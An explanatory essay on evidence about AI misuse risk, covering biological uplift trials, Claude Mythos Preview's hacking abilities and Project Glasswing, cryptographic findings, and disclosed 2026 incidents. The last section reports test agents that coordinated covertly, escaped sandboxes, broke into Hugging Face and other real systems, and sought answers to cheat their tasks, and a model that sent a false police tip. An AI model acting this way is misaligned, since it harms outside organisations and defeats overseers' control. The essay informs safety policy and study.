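An uplift trial is designed like a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. The control group can use the internet. The other group can also use one or more language models, often with the developer's safety filters switched off so that the trial measures what the model can do without them. Everyone gets the same task, such as writing a plan or carrying out a laboratory procedure. Experts then score the work without knowing which group produced it. Because the assignment is random, a large enough gap in the scores is probably due to the model.

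Researchers usually call a gap between groups significant if a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the model made no difference. They also report a confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. A small trial has a wide interval, so "no significant uplift" can mean either that the model doesn't help or that the trial was too small to tell.

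Even a large trial leaves out much of what determines the risk. The volunteers are not trying to kill anyone, so the results don't show how many people would attempt an attack or how long they would persist. Researchers cannot let anyone make a weapon, so they use written plans or harmless substitutes, and they often supply materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

The average result for novices is also weak evidence about the rare person who already has most of the skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring subjects may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Such people are hard to recruit. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* thought that random assignment would work well with about 100 experts, if researchers could find that many.

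### The trials of 2024 and 2025

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first trials, run for RAND, an American research institute. Fifteen teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others with the internet and a language model from summer 2023. Experts found the two sets of plans about equally viable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about two out of three trials. With 15 teams, though, RAND could have detected only a very large effect.

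OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. They answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a 10-point scale of accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI judged that these gains were not statistically significant.

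OpenAI's results were not statistically significant, but Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they would have been without a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level should expect about one false positive even if there are no real effects, so researchers who make many comparisons usually demand stronger evidence from each. The correction also makes real effects easier to miss, which is usually a worse mistake than a false alarm when the harm is irreversible.

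Anthropic's 2025 trial had more influence on a release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic reported that people who used the model without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for the control group. The institute listed no such trial for six other leading developers.

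Groups this small give only a rough estimate, but Anthropic acted without waiting for a firmer one. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific background develop such weapons. It therefore released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. These include measures against misuse and, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), better protection against theft of the model's parameters.

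### Two studies that point in different directions

In February 2026, two groups published studies of novices using much the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The study done in a laboratory found no significant uplift, while the one done at computers found a great deal.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial for Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet and language models. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks representing the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a substitute. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three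 core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

The ratio between these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a model greatly reducing novices' chance of success or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people finished. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need around 300 people in each group, by a standard formula, to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

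The partial results suggest a modest benefit. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

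Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy about 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a large effect. The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

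Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. The study has weaknesses, such as relying on only ten people for the written tests, but these seem unlikely to explain an effect this large.

The one exception was a long virology task for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The control group scored 58% and the group with models 53%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search for it, which suggests that much of the uplift elsewhere came from help with finding and sorting published information. The control group had access to that information too, but most of them did not find it in the time they had.

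The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because completing a laboratory procedure takes more than correct answers. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of planning an experiment correctly from 20% to 60%, and one in ten novices with a correct plan can carry it out. Overall success then triples, from 2% to 6%. But in a trial with 75 people in each group, this would mean about 1.5 successes without the model and 4.5 with it, a difference too small to distinguish confidently from chance. A model could therefore help novices substantially on computer tasks even if a laboratory trial found no significant effect.

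### Whether hands-on skill is the real obstacle

People who think the danger is exaggerated, including Kapoor and Narayanan, rely heavily on the argument that an attacker needs tacit knowledge. The Active Site trial seemed to support them, because most participants with models appeared to have planned the DNA assembly task correctly and then failed to carry it out in the lab.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenged that reading in November. With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, they reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people with access to models as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success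 rate at the hands-on stage was about 41%, not 21%.

Many of the others had received bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. This is good evidence that the trial understates how much newer models can help a novice. But the 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab.

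*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" covers very different abilities. Novices can learn basic techniques in weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is not rare. Jia and colleagues think that people worried about biological attacks should not count on attackers lacking it.

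The Active Site results support part of this. More than half of the control group learned to grow human cells without a teacher or a model, although experts had expected this to be difficult. Nearly everyone in both groups failed the later tasks, even in an equipped laboratory with the materials supplied. Lack of skill therefore remains an obstacle for a novice working alone, but it is weaker and varies more between tasks than sceptics often assume, and better advice from models should weaken it further.

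### Results from newer models

Gupta and colleagues, who mostly worked at Amazon, published one of the largest uplift trials in July 2026. They tested an unreleased frontier model with 527 novices who had taken no more than some college courses in the relevant science. The trial covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants planned with the model from the start, some planned without it, and some wrote a plan without it, then used the model to revise their plan the next day.

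The researchers counted a gain as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant after correction, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

| Type of weapon | Share of the model's instruction that experts rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

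Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. This is the clearest example of an uplift trial that found a danger before release and led to a fix. The biological result is reassuring for this model, but the strict threshold makes the trial more likely to miss a real danger, and nobody tried to carry out the plans.

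Anthropic's recent models look more worrying. *RSP Evaluations*, notes on the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, records a virology trial in which the control group scored 0.27 on average and the best-scoring group, which used the model as an agent, scored 0.68. People who used Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6.

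Anthropic sorts biological and chemical danger into two levels. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating, again with some uncertainty.

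*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with that rating but criticises how Anthropic reached it. The decision may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic apparently asked no outside body to verify the result, although it did so for other risks. Trials with novices also can't measure the second level, because it concerns skilled teams.

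Skilled users are already a real concern. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that the company considered risky. Anthropic blocked them. A scientist with a laboratory may have a legitimate reason for such work, and a trial or a filter cannot easily establish that person's intent.

### Controls on DNA orders

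Most people who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would order the DNA from a company that makes it. These companies can screen orders by comparing them with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening works whether or not the attacker uses AI, which is the advantage Narayanan and Kapoor stress. It also burdens far fewer people than restricting chatbots does.

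Screening has gaps, however. Gounder points to weaknesses in the American system, where Anthropic's decision to block the five users was voluntary and the law provided little backup. Screening works poorly if an attacker can find a company that doesn't do it, and not at all if the attacker gets a pathogen some other way. Models may also help attackers get past screening. SecureBio tests models on this task as part of a set, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outperformed the median expert on the set as a whole.

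The two controls also work better together than either does alone. Suppose, for illustration, that screening stops 90% of attempts and safeguards on models stop half. Of 100 attempts, 50 would get past safeguards alone, 10 past screening alone, and 5 past both. If a government could have only one, it should choose screening. But adding safeguards would still halve the remaining danger, provided that they also stop the model from helping attackers evade screening.

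ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports a policy analysis that reaches a similar view. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop an individual but mostly won't stop a government programme, which other states have to deter. Checks on models therefore matter mainly against individuals and small groups. Screening DNA orders is probably the better first investment against them, because it doesn't depend on every developer cooperating.

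### Fitting trials into a release schedule

A laboratory trial takes too long to run before every model release. Active Site's trial took eight weeks, not counting recruitment, and its results appeared six months after the last session. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic alone published system cards for at least five models.

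The cost of delay matters more here than the quality of the test. In the earlier invented example, a model had a 1% chance of a flaw that would cause $100 billion of irreversible harm, and a check cost $99.5 million, including false alarms. A trial that detected 36% of such flaws, the same as Active Site's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, would prevent $360 million of expected harm, so it would be well worth running. If holding back the model for the trial cost $500 million instead of $50 million, the expected cost would rise to $549.5 million and the trial would not be worth running.

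Governments could avoid most of this cost by funding laboratory trials on their own schedule, perhaps once a year, with the best models then available. If a trial found clear uplift, developers and regulators could presume that later models of similar or greater ability also provide it, unless a developer showed otherwise. A new release would not have to wait for a new trial. The results would also show which quick tests predict success in a laboratory, which developers now mostly have to guess.

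Quick tests are practical before release, but the ones that measure knowledge are becoming less useful. SecureBio had one week in April 2026 to test GPT-5.5, which scored higher than every expert who had taken SecureBio's main virology test. Once every new frontier model outscores the experts, a high score gives a regulator little reason to treat one model differently from another.

Testing whether the safeguards hold is a better use of the time before release. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them, although some questions may have been too innocent to trigger a refusal. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 usually refused dangerous requests, but that a harmless-sounding reason could weaken its refusals, and that some refusals still contained part of the answer. SecureBio did not systematically try to break the safeguards,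 and OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for the test. In a fuller check, people would be paid to try to defeat the whole product, including its filters. Developers of closed models can fix the faults found this way, as Amazon did.

Stricter safeguards also affect honest users. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general release, to be cautious and that they sometimes blocked harmless requests. The blogger TheZvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that the weaker Opus 4.8 answered a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions instead. This is a nuisance for biologists and may slow useful research. But it restricts users much less than withholding the whole model, and Anthropic can narrow the filters or give vetted researchers fuller access after release. Because these false alarms are easy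 to reverse, developers and regulators can reasonably require safeguards on weaker evidence than they would need to block a release.

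## Claude Mythos Preview and software attacks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find security flaws in other people's software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic gave access only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws in it before attackers had a similar tool. A check before release had revealed the dangerous ability and led Anthropic to limit access, although no law required the check or the limit.

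A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Testing whether a model can find vulnerabilities and write exploits is much easier than testing whether it can help with biological weapons, because testers can run the model against a copy of a program on an isolated computer and soon know whether the attack works.

### What the tests found

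The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic tests that produced the first two results. The other two come from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government.

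| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Fully patched programs over which the model gained complete control | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 16 | 22 |
| Complete takeovers of that network in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

Mythos Preview also found flaws that nobody had known about. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash machines remotely. About a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost Anthropic less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. The overnight result is an anecdote, not an uplift trial, and engineers at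 an AI company are not typical novices.

Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do any of this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning. A developer that never tested for hacking could therefore release a similar model without knowing about this ability. This risk is a strong argument for a duty to test.

The AI Security Institute estimated that its simulated network attack would take a person 20 hours. But the network had no staff defending it, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

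In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation in 3 of 10. The institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Anthropic's lead over its main rival was therefore probably short.

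### Who received access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the first partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, the company behind the 2024 outage. Over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

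Anthropic chose organisations whose repairs would protect many others. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small hospital benefits without using the model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

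This leaves out nearly everyone who runs software that only they use. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best tools for defence. Withholding the model from attackers also withheld it from most defenders, which is a drawback of caution. In October, Anthropic opened a wider scheme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its models.

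### Flaws in everyone's software

CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed only computers that ran CrowdStrike's program, and CrowdStrike could correct the file. A model like Mythos Preview endangers people who have never used a language model, because the flaws it finds are in other companies' programs. A hospital can't protect itself by not buying the model, and Anthropic can't send the hospital a fix for its records system. If Anthropic switched the model off, attackers would still have the flaws they had already found with it.

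The usual remedies for bad software do not work well for this harm. The model is not defective in the ordinary sense, because honest programmers want it to find flaws. The hospital has no contract with the developer and would struggle to show which model, if any, the attackers used, so liability alone is too weak here by Shavell's analysis.

Carlini and colleagues, like Kapoor and Narayanan, compare language models to fuzzers, which came to help defenders. They expect the same of language models eventually, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". The comparison is imperfect because Mythos Preview can often both find a crash and work out whether it is useful to an attacker. With a fuzzer, a skilled person typically has to do the second job.

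### How quickly people repair the flaws

The same ability that helps attackers can also help programmers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found over 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

Open-source projects were much slower, partly because many depend on volunteers. By then, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But some of the people who maintain these projects asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

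Maintainers had not caught up by the autumn. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. Some of the remaining reports may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an outside review. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck counted roughly 2,500 reports that maintainers had received about two months earlier, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches. By November, reports had about doubled, but patches had risen by only about half. The comparison is rough because Garrity found inconsistencies in Anthropic's own records.

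A patch protects users only after they install it. A published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview can turn known flaws into exploits before most users have updated. Suppose a hospital installs each patch 60 days after its release, and attackers need 45 days to build an exploit from it. The hospital is exposed for 15 days. If a model lets attackers build the exploit in one day, the hospital is exposed for 59 days. To get back to 15 days of exposure, it would have to install patches within 16 days.

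The value of withholding a model therefore depends on what defenders do with the time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Large companies appear to have used the time fairly well. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that major providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The volunteers behind smaller projects mostly needed more people, so a longer delay alone would have helped them less.

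### Whether Mythos Preview was exceptional

Some security experts think Anthropic exaggerated. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details is a big problem.

Other tools find some of the same flaws. VulnCheck points to a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that a group called AISLE discovered and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity found 18 other cases where maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic's report. Anthropic acknowledges that publicly available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Its customers used one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in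 their own code.

A fair attempt to reproduce the findings with a smaller model would give it a whole program and count its false alarms as well as its discoveries. Showing it the faulty lines and asking what is wrong with them is a much easier test, because most of the work is knowing where to look. A small model that passed the harder test might still be unable to build an exploit. The Firefox result suggests that building exploits was Mythos Preview's larger advance, since Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws in Firefox but could hardly ever exploit them. So even if Schneier is right about finding flaws, Anthropic could still have had good reason to hold Mythos Preview back.

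The severity ratings deserve more suspicion. In April, Anthropic said that its expert contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. But when outside firms and Anthropic assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, they confirmed that rating for only 62%. Garrity found that, among flaws maintainers had also assessed, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Over a thousand serious flaws had still been confirmed by May, so the danger was real, but Anthropic's early totals probably overstated it.

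### Attacks so far

Criminals and governments were using language models to attack computers before Mythos Preview existed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude as an agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions in each operation. The model sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to check its output.

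The attackers had deceived the model about their purpose. Testing its safeguards before release might have found that weakness, but Anthropic caught the campaign after release by monitoring accounts, and banned the accounts involved. It could do this because Claude is a closed model. Anthropic could not retrieve whatever the attackers had already copied.

A more prominent attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and most working-age benefits, on 26 November 2026. The department took its online services down as a precaution, and they were still down on 1 December, although payments continued. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "it was an AI-enabled attack" (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). His office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. Speed is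 some evidence of AI use, but ordinary automated tools are also fast. The government has not published its evidence, named a suspect or explained whether AI helped human hackers or acted as an agent.

The NCSC has reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributes this largely to attack software originally built for security testing, which criminals combine with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It also says that none of the weaknesses exploited were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. AI has made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. As with scam emails, more attacks can do more harm even if none is cleverer than before.

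This evidence favours the sceptics in one respect. The measured rise comes from known flaws and cheap models, so limiting access to Mythos Preview could have done little to prevent it, and installing updates promptly would have done more. In early November, the NCSC's experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. Defenders may be winning, attackers may not have caught up, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Horne nevertheless warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

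### Weaknesses in the mathematics

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer confirm that a website or an update is genuine. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They promptly told the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods, and describe the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public.

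An earlier sign of this ability came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, whereas the December announcement concerns cryptography that people rely on.

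Replacing cryptography is slower than patching one program, because every company and government that uses a weak method has to switch. The replacements are "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and which the US government chose to resist future quantum computers. On 2 December, before the two companies explained their part, the government urged organisations to switch faster. Eight large technology companies backed that call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

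Some of the possible harm could not be undone. If a weakness affects encryption, an attacker who has already copied encrypted messages might later read them, and no update can protect those copies. The companies have not said which methods are affected, so outsiders cannot judge how likely this is.

This is the best example so far of a check before release working as its supporters hope. The tests revealed the danger while few people had access to the models, and defenders received a warning before any public release. A developer that had skipped the tests might have learned of the weaknesses from an attack. But the testing also created dangerous knowledge, which the companies now have to protect from theft. The companies also acknowledge that refusing to release the models can't stop another laboratory from making the same discovery.

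### Restraint without a rule

Anthropic's limits on Mythos-class models have changed several times. In May, Anthropic said in an update that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 2 June it said it had yet to develop those safeguards. Later that month it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with cautious filters. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause does not withdraw models already public.

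Filters have the same difficulty here as with persuasive emails, because an attacker and a defender may make exactly the same request, and a filter then either blocks both or lets both through. Checking who the user is solves part of the problem, so Anthropic gives verified professionals fuller access. Stolen or resold accounts weaken these checks, as the NCSC's report of illegal resellers shows.

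AI companies have shown more restraint than a cynic would have predicted. Anthropic gave up revenue from its most capable model for about two months and paid for much of its partners' use of it. In September, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and planned to limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so a reputation for caution may have been valuable to them, but new customers were valuable too.

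Each company decides for itself which models are too dangerous to release, who gets early access and when the danger has passed. Outsiders can't easily check those decisions. Anthropic has published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of flaws it can't yet disclose, so that it can later prove what it knew and when. This guards against invented discoveries, but it doesn't show whether the filters are good enough. No American law would have stopped a competitor with the same test results as Anthropic from releasing its model immediately, and sharing models with the government under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary.

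In his essay, Amodei announces voluntary steps and calls for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposals, which include required risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Some critics consider this too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days.

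## Agents that acted on outside systems before release

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that language models under test had broken into other companies' computers. A model in such a test only writes text, but a program runs the commands it writes, so what it can affect depends on what that program and the surrounding network allow.

Developers try to limit a model's access to outside systems before release by running it in a sandbox. A sandbox can fail because someone leaves a route to those systems open or the model finds one that nobody knew about. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had internet access by accident, while OpenAI's escaped.

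### OpenAI's test and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had reduced their safeguards to see the models' full ability.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for the answers. They ran commands on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took a limited amount of private data. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on another cloud platform. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used exposed passwords to enter four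 accounts on four other services. OpenAI's own customers lost no data.

Much of this was unnecessary even for cheating. Most of the agents already had the right flag but had read that the test would also check how they found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. The agents also rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

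Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm about the company's own systems on 19 July, ten days after the agents first broke into an outside system, and OpenAI traced the attack to its models the next day. In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not understand what this meant. They had the damaged system rebuilt, and testing resumed.

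OpenAI then restricted access to the research model that did most of the damage. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training while the company strengthened its research systems. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

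### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. It found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran it.

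| Model | Effect on real systems | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Noted that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's systems | Considered this, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
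| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

These intrusions took little skill. Anthropic found them within two days of starting its review and notified the companies three days later. Neither of the two companies it could reach had noticed anything.

The first search missed a fourth case, which *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added in September. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. SecurityWeek reported that METR, an independent evaluation group, is investigating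 the four cases over an initial eight weeks.

Other testers had similar trouble. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it gave Mythos 5 a flag-finding task. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

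### A false tip to the police

The next disclosure included a task unrelated to hacking, in which Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

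CBS News reported that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police had been unaware of it until then. A more plausible tip, left uncorrected that long, could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

Anthropic published this and other cases on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had also used a basic flaw to run commands on a server and had reached data that websites restricted or charged for. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

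Anthropic also began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reported that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

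### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had just disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including entering government websites without authorisation. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

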